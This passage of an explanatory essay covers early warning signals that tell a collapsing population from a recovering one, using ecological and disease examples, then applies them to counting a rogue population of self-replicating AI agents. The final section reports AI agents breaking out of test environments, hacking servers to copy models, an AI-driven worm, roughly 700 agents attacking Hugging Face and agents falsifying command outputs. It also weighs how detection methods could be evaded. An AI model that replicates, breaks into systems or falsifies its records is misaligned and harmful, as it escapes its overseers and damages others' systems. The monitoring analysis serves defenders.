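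The comparison with count-based signals somewhat favours the traits. The team measured speed and length directly from each video but calculated the coefficient of variation of the counts over a window of half the record, so a recent rise takes longer to show. The team also tested the standard deviation and autocorrelation of the counts. Because the coefficient of variation was one of three indicators tested, the team treats it as only a potential warning.

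The traits and the counts were not fully independent either. The software could miss cells that were not moving, and the counts jumped each day when the team topped up the dishes with water, because this set still cells moving. The team removed this daily cycle and checked the counts against videos, which agreed closely. In a less careful programme, a change in behaviour would look like a fall in numbers if animals became sluggish or hid more.

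Flatworms produced no such sequence. Numbers began to fall as soon as these predators arrived and differed clearly from the controls after about three generations, but speed and length showed no clear trend. *Paramecium* can respond to such predators by swimming more slowly and becoming rounder, but the researchers think that predation may have been too heavy, and the dishes too small, for these defences to matter. The result agrees with the model, in which numbers fall first if the pressure arrives too fast.

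A lack of change in behaviour can be a bad sign. *Timeline to collapse* gives the example of lizards that evolved without snakes and may not recognise one as dangerous. Researchers monitoring these lizards would see no change in their behaviour, and the lizards would be easier for a snake to catch than ones that hide.

A more serious gap is that every copper-treated population collapsed, so the experiment could not show how often cells slow down and then recover. Two of the dishes with flatworms did not collapse, but the team excluded them to avoid confusing changes that precede a collapse with changes in a population adapting to the stress. That was reasonable for establishing the order of events before a collapse, but without survivors nobody can work out how often the sequence leads to one.

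### Whales and seabirds

The best-known field case comes from commercial whaling. In *Body size shifts and early warning signals precede the historic collapse* (2017), Clements, Blanchard and colleagues analysed the lengths of caught whales. Average length fell by up to 4 metres over 70 years, and warning signals were detectable up to 40 years before the global collapse of the stocks.

Clapham and Ivashchenko (2018), in *Whaling catch data are not reliable for analyzing body size shifts*, argue that much of this decline may not reflect a real change in the whales' size. Soviet and Japanese whalers falsified the lengths of sperm whales, and the Soviets did so to hide catches below the legal minimum of 11.6 metres. Whaling in the Southern Hemisphere also moved north from the edge of the ice, where most sperm whales were large males, to waters with smaller females and young. In the early 1960s,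 whalers switched from the largest blue whales to a smaller subspecies. Both shifts would lower the average length in the records even if whales grew as large as before.

The blue whales also don't work as an example of early warning because, according to Clapham and Ivashchenko, the reported drop in length came after the Antarctic population had fallen to 1% of its former size. They accept that overhunting probably reduced average lengths and that reliable records might show this. They also cite a 2017 assessment that found Japanese records of southern fin whales were probably reliable, with some exceptions. But the 40-year warning for sperm and blue whales should not count as evidence.

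Clements, Blanchard and Nash (2018) thanked their critics for pointing out the problems in *Reply to 'Whaling catch data are not reliable'*. *Science at Risk* (Viblanc, Huchard and colleagues, 2025), a call for funding long-term studies, nevertheless presents the whales as a good example of early warning and does not mention the dispute.

Seabirds gave a different result. In conference slides, Duncan O'Brien reports that numbers fell in every population while body weight stayed relatively stable, so body weight would not have warned of the declines. The records of behaviour were too short for a proper comparison. O'Brien suggests either that these birds have little capacity to absorb stress by changing or that their populations are already in an extinction vortex.

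### What a changed trait can mean

Suppose that fewer albatrosses follow fishing boats than ten years ago. Many albatrosses die on fishing gear, and Viblanc and colleagues report that a bird's attraction to boats depends on its age, sex and boldness, and that boldness is heritable. The remaining birds may have learned to avoid boats. The boldest birds may have died, leaving shyer ones to breed, which would be adaptation and might help save the population. Or the population may be dying out, starting with the ages and sexes that follow boats most. The population's prospects differ among these cases, but a count of the birds following boats would not distinguish them.

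The results for *Paramecium* were similarly ambiguous. Swimming speed fell and then seemed to level off before numbers declined. Cerini and colleagues point out that anyone who measured only speed could have concluded that the cells had adjusted successfully to the copper. They may instead have reached the slowest speed at which they could still function.

Counts and traits together therefore need some further measurements, which differ according to the explanation that the observer wants to test.

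| Explanation of the changed trait | After a move to unstressed conditions | Births and deaths while the pressure lasts | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from stress | Individuals recover slowly or not at all | Deaths rise or births fall | Numbers fall soon |
| Plastic adjustment | Individuals change back, and offspring develop normally | Little change until the adjustment reaches its limit | Safe for now, at risk if the pressure keeps rising |
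| Adaptation | Offspring keep the new trait | Births recover relative to deaths | Safe while useful variation lasts |
| Different individuals in the sample | No individual has changed | No change | Depends on why the sample changed |

The best test of whether a change is heritable is to raise offspring away from the pressure, preferably for two generations, because stressed mothers can also produce poor offspring. For animals too large or rare to breed in captivity, researchers can follow marked individuals. If the average behaviour of albatrosses changes while each bird keeps its habits, different birds are surviving, whereas changes within individual birds come from learning, ageing or suffering.

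For plastic changes, the observer also needs to know how much further the trait can change. Cerini, Childs and Clements propose measuring a trait's buffering capacity, the difference between its normal value and its value when the next signal in the sequence appears. If swimming speed can drop by 30% before body length starts to fall, a population that has slowed by 25% is close to that point. Measuring the capacity requires someone to have already watched a similar population pass that point. The capacity may also differ between populations of the same species because of their history and genetic makeup.

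Evidence that a trait is evolving does not prove that the population is safe. The lag model gives an example, with the best trait value again moving at 0.05 per generation. The last line of the table describes a population just as its growth reaches zero.

| Heritable variation G | Trait's speed per generation | Lag behind the best value | Growth gap between individuals one unit apart | State of the population |
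|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | Healthy |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.20 | Keeping up, with slower recovery |
| 0.125 | 0.04 | 3.16 | 0.32 | About to die out |

The trait changes at almost the same speed in all three populations, so that speed alone can't distinguish them. But selection is stronger in the dying population than in the healthy one. The growth gap in the table, between individuals half a unit ahead of the average and those half a unit behind it, is three times as large in the dying population. An observer who recorded each individual's trait, survival and offspring could therefore estimate how far the population had fallen behind.

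This estimate fails if selection weakens at large lags, as in Osmond and Klausmeier's model. A small growth gap could then mean either that the population is close to its best trait value or that it is so far behind that few individuals survive and reproduce well. Average births and deaths distinguish the two cases, because growth would be high in the first and low in the second.

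## Telling a recovering population from a collapsing one

A farmer who has nearly wiped out a pest needs to know whether the survivors are dying out or about to multiply, and conservationists need to know the same about a stock they have just protected. The usual warning signals can't distinguish the two cases, because slow recovery from disturbances shows only that a threshold is near, and a population can approach a threshold from either side.

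### Slow recovery on both sides of a threshold

In the removal model, a population recovers at a rate of r − h when the removal h is smaller than the growth rate r. When h is larger, the only stable level is zero, and any animals that arrive from elsewhere decline at a rate of h − r. With r = 0.6, the population returns to its usual level at a rate of 0.1 a day when h = 0.5, and returns to zero at the same rate when h = 0.7.

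Beyond the threshold, there are animals to count only if new ones keep arriving from elsewhere. The table assumes that two arrive each day in a habitat that could hold 1,000.

| Daily removal | Average population | Recovery rate | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 343 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 185 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 (threshold) | 58 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

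An autocorrelation of 0.89 could come from 185 animals that can sustain themselves or from 18 that would die out without newcomers. A fall from 0.93 to 0.89 is also ambiguous, because removal may have dropped to 0.5 or risen to 0.7. The average count can distinguish the two, since it triples if removal dropped and falls by two thirds if removal rose.

Recovery can slow even when no threshold is near. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026) show in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* that variance and return time can grow in some systems whose stability has not changed. They use this growth to anticipate waves of infection that involve no bifurcation.

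### A rescue hidden in the total

The average count is a good guide only once a population has settled, and a population in the middle of evolutionary rescue has not settled. In the simplest model that Uecker and colleagues describe, a common susceptible type declines while a rare resistant type grows. Suppose the susceptible type starts at 1,000 individuals and declines at a continuous rate of 0.3 a day, while the resistant type starts at 5 and grows at 0.2 a day. After t days there are 1,000 × exp(−0.3t) susceptible individuals and 5 × exp(0.2t) resistant ones.

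| Day | Susceptible | Resistant | Total | Resistant share | Growth rate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 | 0.5% | −0.30 |
| 5 | 223 | 14 | 237 | 6% | −0.27 |
| 8 | 91 | 25 | 115 | 21% | −0.19 |
| 10 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 43% | −0.09 |
| 11.4 | 33 | 49 | 82 | 60% | 0 |
| 15 | 11 | 100 | 111 | 90% | +0.15 |
| 20 | 2 | 273 | 275 | 99% | +0.20 |

The total population's growth rate is −0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the resistant share, so the total stops falling when p reaches 60%. The counts on days 8 and 15 are almost the same, although the population is shrinking on day 8 and growing on day 15. Between days 9 and 14 the total stays between 82 and 98, so an observer could mistake it for a small, stable remnant.

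Accurate counts would show the decline slowing by day 8. But a decline can also slow because the pressure has eased or because the last survivors are hard to reach. The population's composition is a more specific sign and changes earlier. By day 5 the resistant share has grown more than tenfold, while the total is still falling almost as fast as at the start.

Two samples are enough to measure the difference between the resistant and susceptible types' growth rates. The ratio of resistant to susceptible individuals is 0.005 on day 0 and 0.061 on day 5, and ln(0.061/0.005)/5 gives a difference of 0.5 a day. This calculation doesn't use the total population, so it can't show whether the population is recovering. If stronger pressure lowered both growth rates by 0.4 a day, each day's shares would be unchanged, but the resistant type would be shrinking too. The population would number 32 on day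 5 and fewer than 2 on day 10. A rising resistant share therefore counts as rescue only if the resistant type's own numbers are growing.

Chance also matters while the resistant type is rare. Suppose its growth rate of 0.2 comes from 0.5 births and 0.3 deaths per individual per day. Each resistant individual's line then has a 60% chance of dying out, so the chance that all five lines die out is about 8%. With 14 resistant individuals, as on day 5, that chance is below 0.1%.

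Uecker and colleagues point out that identifying rescue in the wild requires showing that the population would have gone extinct without evolution. In the example, the susceptible type's growth rate shows this, because a population of that type alone would keep shrinking. They find the strongest real evidence in drug resistance, where people deliberately cause the decline and monitor it closely. They cite U-shaped curves from cancer and from HIV, where researchers used a two-type model like this one to estimate the growth rates.

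### Signals before a fish stock recovers

If slow recovery from disturbances appears on both sides of a threshold, it might also be a sign that a collapsed population is about to come back. Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019), in *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, tested this on cod in a model of 12 interacting North Sea fish species. They applied the recorded fishing pressure from 1967 to 2010, then held fishing constant until 2040, which kept the cod collapsed. They then cut fishing to zero over 10 to 50 years. The cod recovered in all 1,500 of these runs, but in none of the 300 control runs, where fishing never eased.

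The team computed the autocorrelation and coefficient of variation of the cod's biomass, along with the average and spread of body size. They tested all 15 combinations of these four measures, counting a signal when the combined index rose two standard deviations above its running average. Autocorrelation combined with the spread of body size was the most reliable. When fishing declined most slowly, this index gave a signal before more than 86% of recoveries and false alarms in 13% of the controls. Requiring signals in two consecutive years lowered false alarms to 7% and still detected up to 83% of recoveries. A few signals came more than 40 years ahead, but most came much closer to the recovery.

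Signals of recovery differ from signals of collapse only in how they use body size. Autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation should rise before either event, so body size indicates which one is coming. The average and spread of body size shrink before an overfished population collapses, so the team treated increases in them as a sign of recovery. In simulations, signals from biomass alone were weak.

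Every run with reduced fishing recovered and no other run did, so an index that only detected the change in fishing would have had the same success rate. A harder test, closer to what a fishery manager needs to know, would include runs in which fishing was reduced but not by enough for recovery.

Clements and colleagues also analysed survey data from two real stocks. In North Sea cod, signals appeared in several consecutive years from 2011, but they only just crossed the threshold and came from only three of the 15 combinations, all of which included body size. The spawning stock had been growing since 2006, so these signals confirmed a recovery already visible in the biomass. Western Baltic cod, which biologists did not think was recovering, gave no signal. But this analysis had only nine years of baseline data, and the method performed poorly in simulations with short baselines, so the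 lack of a signal is weak evidence that the stock was not recovering. The team warns that a recovery in the Baltic could still be close.

Managers usually start watching a population closely only after it is in trouble, so they may have better data for judging a recovery than they had for predicting the collapse.

### Eliminating a disease

People who fight infectious diseases want to drive pathogens extinct, and pathogens also evolve. A disease can sustain itself if its reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects, is above 1. Below 1, it persists only if cases keep arriving from elsewhere. In *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*, O'Regan and Drake (2013) worked out how early warning signals should change as the reproduction number approaches 1 from above, as in a vaccination campaign, and from below, as when vaccination lapses.

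One of their models describes a disease that leaves no immunity, and the other a disease such as measles that leaves lasting immunity. The first is essentially the removal model with newcomers, where infections correspond to animals, uninfected people to habitat, recovery to removal, and imported cases to newcomers.

| Signal | Elimination, no immunity | Elimination, lasting immunity | Return of the disease |
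|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | Rises | Rises, but may fall close to the threshold | Rises |
| Variance | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Coefficient of variation | Rises | Rises | Usually falls |

The coefficient of variation is the only signal that tends to move in opposite directions before elimination and before a return, whether or not the disease leaves immunity. This is because its denominator, the average number of infections, falls before elimination and rises before a return. An observer who already follows the average therefore learns little from the coefficient about which is coming.

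In 500 simulations of each case, signals of elimination were close to perfect, while signals of a return did about as well as chance. However, O'Regan and Drake used much longer records for elimination, which took 450 to 470 years in the main runs, than for the approach to a return, which took 10 to 30. Record length is probably not the whole explanation, since most signals in the immunity model still worked when elimination took about 28 years. A disease that is about to return also causes very few cases, so chance dominates the counts.

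The theory concerns the number of people infected at one time, but health authorities usually record new cases. Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, explain that the variance of new cases is roughly equal to their average. The variance therefore rises before a disease returns and falls before elimination, but again the average does the same.

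*Monitoring the Path to the Elimination of Infectious Diseases* (Drake and Hay, 2017) describes two situations that a campaign manager needs to tell apart. If vaccination has already pushed the reproduction number below 1, the manager only has to keep going until the last chains of infection die out. If it has only brought the number close to 1, the campaign needs more effort. The two situations can look alike because cases are rare in both.

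In a simulated smallpox campaign in a population of 100,000, vaccination crossed the threshold after 31 years, but the virus survived for much longer. The coefficient of variation rose before the threshold, fluctuated erratically after it and finally fell as the virus died out. The rise looked much the same when the simulated authorities recorded only 5% of cases, because missing a constant share of cases lowers the standard deviation and the average together.

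Drake and Hay also extrapolated the rise to forecast when the campaign would cross the threshold. Their forecasts were slightly early on average, with a bias below 1%. But that percentage is relative to the crossing date, year 381 of the simulation, so the bias could be almost four years in a 31-year campaign. They also fitted each forecast to data up to the point where the signal reached 75% of its maximum, which a manager would not know in advance.

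Stopping a campaign during the long tail lets the disease return. In Sri Lanka, malaria cases rose from 17 in 1963 to 440,644 in 1968 (Harris, Hay and Drake, 2020, *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*). A disease may also cause no outbreak for some time after conditions allow one (Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues, 2016, *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*), so a few years without an outbreak after a campaign ends do not prove that the reproduction number is below 1.

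### Detecting a disease's return

Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022) tested the signals on realistic epidemics in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*. They fitted models to 11 years of weekly measles reports from four cities in Niger, then simulated measles returning after a large outbreak and being eliminated by vaccination. Variance and autocorrelation both rose before measles returned and detected the return well, unless it came quickly. Before elimination, variance fell and autocorrelation was unreliable.

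Tredennick and colleagues found the return of a disease easier to detect than its elimination. O'Regan and Drake found the reverse, so which is easier probably depends on the disease and the length of the record. In both of Tredennick and colleagues' scenarios, the average number of cases was among the best indicators, and the more elaborate statistics added little to it.

Harris and colleagues studied the return of malaria on two tea plantations in Kericho, where chloroquine had controlled the disease until a large outbreak in April 1993. Researchers attribute the outbreak to the parasite's evolving resistance to the drug. Harris and colleagues computed ten statistics from the monthly cases between December 1981, when the drug was still fully effective, and the outbreak. Nine rose, and five gave a statistically significant signal at some point. Autocorrelation gave its signal about two years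 before the outbreak, and variance only four months before. The earliest signal, from changes in the variance, appeared 65 months before the outbreak but disappeared within a few months.

The evidence is weaker than these lead times suggest. The team judged significance by shuffling the monthly counts, the faulty comparison that Boettiger and Hastings warn against. Southall and colleagues add that nobody has tested the method on a series that was not followed by an outbreak. The average number of cases also rose almost continuously throughout the period, so anyone watching it would have expected an outbreak.

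Still, the case shows that adaptation does not always hide the signals. When a drug keeps a parasite's reproduction number below 1, each gain in resistance brings that number closer to 1, so chains of infection should take longer to die out. Resistant parasites had been spreading in Kenya since the early 1980s, so testing for resistance might have revealed the danger about a decade ahead.

Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, examined 27 European countries and found that the usual early warning statistics generally fell before the second wave rather than rising as expected. They attribute this to transmission beginning to rise before cases had settled after the first wave, so that the tail of that wave dominated the statistics. In their simulations, the signals rose as expected when transmission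 stayed low for 200 days between waves. When it stayed low for only 50 days, variance and autocorrelation initially fell whether or not a second wave followed.

At another stage of the pandemic, restrictions in Germany were strong enough to suppress the circulating variant but not the more transmissible alpha variant. Total cases therefore fell while alpha cases grew, as in the two-type example. Uecker and colleagues note that counts by variant made it possible to predict the rebound before total cases began to rise.

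Algorithms that combine many signals have done better than single signals. Brett and Rohani (2020) trained one on simulated epidemics, and when they applied it to real records, it predicted the return of mumps in England four years ahead. Southall and colleagues report that it flagged every US state where whooping cough returned, but also 30–50% of the states where the disease did not.

### A procedure for telling them apart

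An observer can combine three measurements while the pressure stays constant. If the pressure has eased, population growth may not be evidence of adaptation, so the observer should record the pressure as carefully as the population counts.

Multiplying the total population by a type's share gives the number of that type. Its growth rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its later number to its earlier one, divided by the number of days between them. In the two-type example, the resistant type grows from 14 on day 5 to 30 on day 9, a rate of about 0.2 per day. This counts as recovery if the rate is above zero by clearly more than its error. If every type is shrinking, the population is heading for extinction. If numbers are already high, a growth rate near zero may only reflect crowding.

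A type whose share of the population rises steadily may be rescuing it, and an observer can look for such a type without knowing in advance which types matter. The rising share indicates recovery only if the type's own numbers are also growing, which is harder to establish. Suppose the population is a thousand times larger than in the example, with the same proportions, and the observer identifies the type of 100 individuals on each of days 5 and 9. The rise in the resistant share would be about five times its standard error, but the resistant type's estimated growth rate would be 0.20 with a standard error of 0.11. With 400 individuals each day, that error would fall to about 0.05.

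Identification errors can also make a rescue look much slower than it is. If the test misclassifies 2% of susceptible individuals as resistant, the estimated gap between the growth rates over the first five days falls from 0.5 to about 0.23 a day.

One test is to time the population's return from a small shock. The observer can cause the shock or wait for a natural one, but the population must have settled first. In the example, removing a fifth of the population on day 20 would only set its growth back by about a day. It would not return to its earlier path until crowding set in, so the measured recovery rate would be zero even though the population was thriving.

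In a settled population, the observer should repeat the test and compare the change in return times with the change in the average count. The removal model with newcomers gives four possible interpretations of this comparison.

| | Average count rising | Average count falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns getting slower** | A suppressed population is close to sustaining itself again | A self-sustaining population is nearing collapse |
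| **Returns getting faster** | A self-sustaining population is recovering | The population is past the threshold and survives only through newcomers |

Both readings in the left column count as recovery, though in the upper one the population has not yet crossed the threshold. The lower right reading needs checking, because losing habitat while the pressure eases can also make a smaller population recover faster. If the observer can keep newcomers out of one area, the population there will dwindle unless it can sustain itself without them.

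When the measurements disagree, the growth rates of each type should count most, since they show directly whether anything in the population can increase under the current pressure. Someone deciding whether to end a control campaign should also demand stronger evidence of extinction than of recovery. Southall and colleagues make the same point about disease, where the error to avoid is wrongly declaring it eliminated. Even if an observer has identified 100 individuals and found none resistant, resistant ones could still make up 3% of the population, six times their share at the start of the example.

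## Counting a hidden population of software agents

A health ministry trying to eliminate a disease has clinics that report cases and a definition of a case. It would be much harder to monitor a rogue AI population, meaning copies of an AI system that run and replicate outside anyone's authorised control. Nobody has to report them, and it is not obvious what to count as one individual.

By early December 2026, no one had publicly reported a self-sustaining population of this kind. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue behaviour into four types. AI agents have already done two of these, breaking out of the environments meant to contain them and breaking into other people's systems. The other two, full escape and infiltrating organisations from inside, remain hypothetical.

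### How close AI models are to replicating

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described rogue replication as a distinct threat in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that each test one component of replication. They found that none of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat at the time, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving quickly.

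Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) have since tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told AI agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and run on one graphics processor, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. The Claude models copied a downloadable model because they have no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

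These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs (19%) where it cooperated, but it refused in another 77, so its success rate over all runs was 7%. When its copies attacked further servers, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. Each step used a different server, so the copies may have been as capable as the original but faced harder targets. In a separate test, a chain of copies spread across three more machines in different countries in 2 hours 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

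In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. After a week it had copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, equivalent to doubling every 1.6 days, and the longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. The team deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment, so the experiment provides little evidence of how visible a hostile one would be.

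The newest tests concern cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. On a simulated network of eight devices, a larger model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

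The simulated devices had an open port that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' software launched the agents and that the agents had instructions to spread. He's right that the test doesn't show an AI escaping on its own initiative, but it shows that the copying steps work on undefended targets. A person could also release such a worm on purpose.

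None of these tests shows that a population could sustain itself. That would require each copy to set up, on average, at least one working successor before someone shuts it down, just as a disease needs a reproduction number of at least 1 to persist. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would need about three attempts, and at 6% about 17. The test machines had planted weaknesses and nobody was defending them, so the success rate on real machines could be far lower.

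It is also unclear how much such a population could evolve. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This fits the definition of adaptation if later copies keep inheriting the notes, although the models did not change. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can also evolve by copying and mutating their weights. Selection lowered their mutation rate, and unlike an organism, a language model can cut that rate to zero. For a large model, replicating by teaching its offspring is still too difficult and expensive.

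AI companies may publish less about replication in future. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

### Counting agents inside a company

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is a useful test of how well people can count agents, because OpenAI had records of what its agents did. The agents did not spread by copying themselves, so they were not a rogue AI population in the sense used here.

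Investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, far more than the one or two first suspected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). One investigator writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had assumed a few agents had broken out separately.

The higher count also has limits. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigation covered only that week, although agents had used such boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued afterwards. More than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had falsified. These were obvious tests, and the investigators saw no agent succeed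 in editing the original records. Still, a count should rely on records that the agents cannot write to.

Anthropic's models also reached real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner left the test environment connected. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Systematic logging would probably raise the number of recorded incidents even if agents behaved no differently.

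### What to count as one copy

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including its weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. This definition suits a model that runs on one computer but is awkward to apply to other arrangements.

The 15 TV boxes split one model between them, so they held only one copy. If one box failed, the copy would presumably stop unless another device took over its share. In Guan and colleagues' worm, machines too weak to run a model sent their questions to copies on stronger machines, so one copy could support many infected devices. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a model hosted elsewhere. These agents only have to copy the text files, so by the strict definition they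 never replicate, even if there are thousands of them.

Suppose 1,000 infected devices depend on 20 copies of a model, and defenders remove ten of the copies. The number of infected machines barely changes, but the population loses half its capacity to plan further attacks. The loss may be temporary if the remaining copies can take over the devices that relied on the removed ones. During a decline, a defender would therefore need to count machines and working copies separately.

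### What researchers learned from botnets

Botnets, networks of infected computers that take orders from an operator, are the closest thing to a rogue AI population that anyone has tracked for years. Researchers often count the infected computers with a sinkhole, a server that they control at an internet address the computers contact for instructions, and that records the computers that connect to it.

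A sinkhole records internet addresses rather than individual machines. In 2009 researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over the Torpig botnet for ten days. About 1.25 million addresses contacted them, but identifying codes sent by the infected machines showed that there were only about 183,000 machines. Internet providers often give a machine a new address, so one machine can be counted several times. The count can also be too low, because all the computers in an office may share one address.

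Moheeb Abu Rajab and colleagues showed in 2007 that estimates of botnet size differed widely because researchers were counting different things. One is the footprint, which is every machine the botnet has ever infected, and another is the live population, which is only the machines connected at a given time. Because the footprint can never fall, anyone looking for signs of collapse needs to measure the live population.

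Conficker, a worm that began spreading in 2008, has one of the longest records. In 2015, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten analysed its sinkhole data, which records infected machines contacting domains that defenders had taken over. They used hourly counts of IP addresses because few machines change address within an hour. Six years after the takeover, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the attackers had abandoned the worm. National clean-up campaigns had not visibly changed the rate of decline.

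The Emotet botnet shows why counting only active software can mislead. Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021, and that April an update distributed by German police removed the malware from infected machines. Emotet returned in November, partly through machines infected with different malware, TrickBot. A count of active Emotet machines would have been close to zero for months, but it would have missed the people and code that could restart the botnet. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a copy of the weights stored on a machine that is switched off.

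AI agents would probably be harder to count than these botnets. Machines infected with Conficker kept contacting addresses that researchers could predict. Zhou and Freeman note that a small AI replicator would have no central point to shut off, and neither does Guan and colleagues' worm. Without a shared point of contact, defenders would have no obvious place to put a sinkhole.

### What a defender might see

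Defenders would have to combine several partial views of the population.

| Evidence | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute use | Machines running a model unexpectedly | Devices that nobody monitors |
| Payments | Accounts renting computers | Copies on stolen machines |
| Network traffic | Transfers of model files | Copies already in place, and agents made of small text files |
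| Requests to AI companies | Agents that rely on a company's model | Agents that carry their own model |
| Seized copies | Individual copies, with their exact version | Copies that are harder to find |

Heavy compute use is easiest to see in a data centre, where an operator pays for the electricity and notices when a graphics processor is busy. The owner of a TV box has little reason to check what it's doing. Payments help in counting agents only if the agents pay for their computing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), that an escaped system might pay for its own computers or run on a service whose paying customer does not know it is there.

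Network traffic is a good way to detect large models. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. Small models are harder to detect this way. Saxton's 1-billion-parameter model took up 768 megabytes, so a 9-billion-parameter model compressed the same way would take up about 7 gigabytes, roughly the size of a long high-definition film.

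Traffic is also a measure of how many copies are created, not how many are running. If defenders see 100 transfers a day and each copy lasts ten days on average, about 1,000 copies are running once numbers have settled. If clean-up halves the average lifetime to five days but transfers continue at 100 a day, the population falls to 500 and defenders can't see the decline in the traffic. They would also need an estimate of how long copies last, which they could get by following a sample of known copies until each one stops.

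Seized copies provide the best information about what is spreading, because investigators can compare their weights, notes and instructions. But seized copies are a biased sample. If defenders mostly seize copies in data centres, a variant that does well on household devices will look rare until it has already spread widely.

### When detection changes

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running and defenders detect 50% of them. Some copies then move to devices that nobody monitors, and detection drops to 25%. The count falls from 500 to 250 even though the population has not changed, so the drop looks like a successful campaign.

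The warning signals are wrong too. If a window has 15 daily counts of 500 followed by 15 of 250, with no other variation, the coefficient of variation is 0.33 and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.90. The logistic population has the same autocorrelation at a daily removal of 0.5, close to its tipping point. A defender who looked only at the count and these two signals would conclude that the population was falling and recovering slowly from disturbances. Removing the trend with a smoother would correct only part of this error.

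Falling detection can also hide growth, though not for long. If the population doubles every four days, the drop from 50% to 25% hides only one doubling. To keep the count flat for 40 days, detection would have to fall by a factor of about 1,000, from 50% to 0.05%. A steady count is therefore fairly good evidence against fast, sustained growth, but it is much less useful for telling whether a population is stable or changing slowly.

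Ecologists face the same problem when animals become harder to find, and one of their standard methods, mark and recapture, may help here. Suppose one team finds 200 copies from network traffic, and another independently finds 150 from compute use. If 30 of those 150 are also on the traffic team's list, that team's detection rate is about 20%, and its 200 copies imply a population of about 1,000. If the traffic team later finds only 100 copies, 15 of them on the compute team's list, its detection rate has halved to 10% but the estimate is still 1,000.

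The estimate assumes that a copy on one list is no more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful, since a carelessly run copy might be easy to find by any method. If this raised the overlap in the first survey to 60, the estimate would be only 500. A hidden group that neither team can detect does not affect the calculation, so the result is better treated as a minimum. Both teams also need a reliable way to tell when two sightings are of the same copy, and internet addresses can do this badly, as the Torpig figures show.

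Defenders could measure their detection rate more directly by placing harmless test programs on machines and counting how many their monitors find. That rate would apply to real agents only if the test programs behaved enough like them, which is hard to know before anyone has caught a real agent.

### When the counts are noisy

As with animal counts, random errors lower the measured autocorrelation. It equals the true autocorrelation multiplied by the share of the measured variance that comes from real fluctuations. If errors and real fluctuations have the same variance, that share is half, and a true autocorrelation of 0.90 appears as 0.45. A defender using daily counts would then infer a recovery rate of 0.80 a day, almost eight times the true rate of 0.105.

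Partial detection produces this kind of noise by itself. Suppose the population averages 1,000 copies with a standard deviation of 50, and each copy has the same chance of being detected every day, regardless of whether other copies are detected or whether it was detected the day before.

| Copies detected | Average count | Variance from real fluctuations | Variance from chance detection | Measured autocorrelation, if the true value is 0.90 |
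|---|---|---|---|---|
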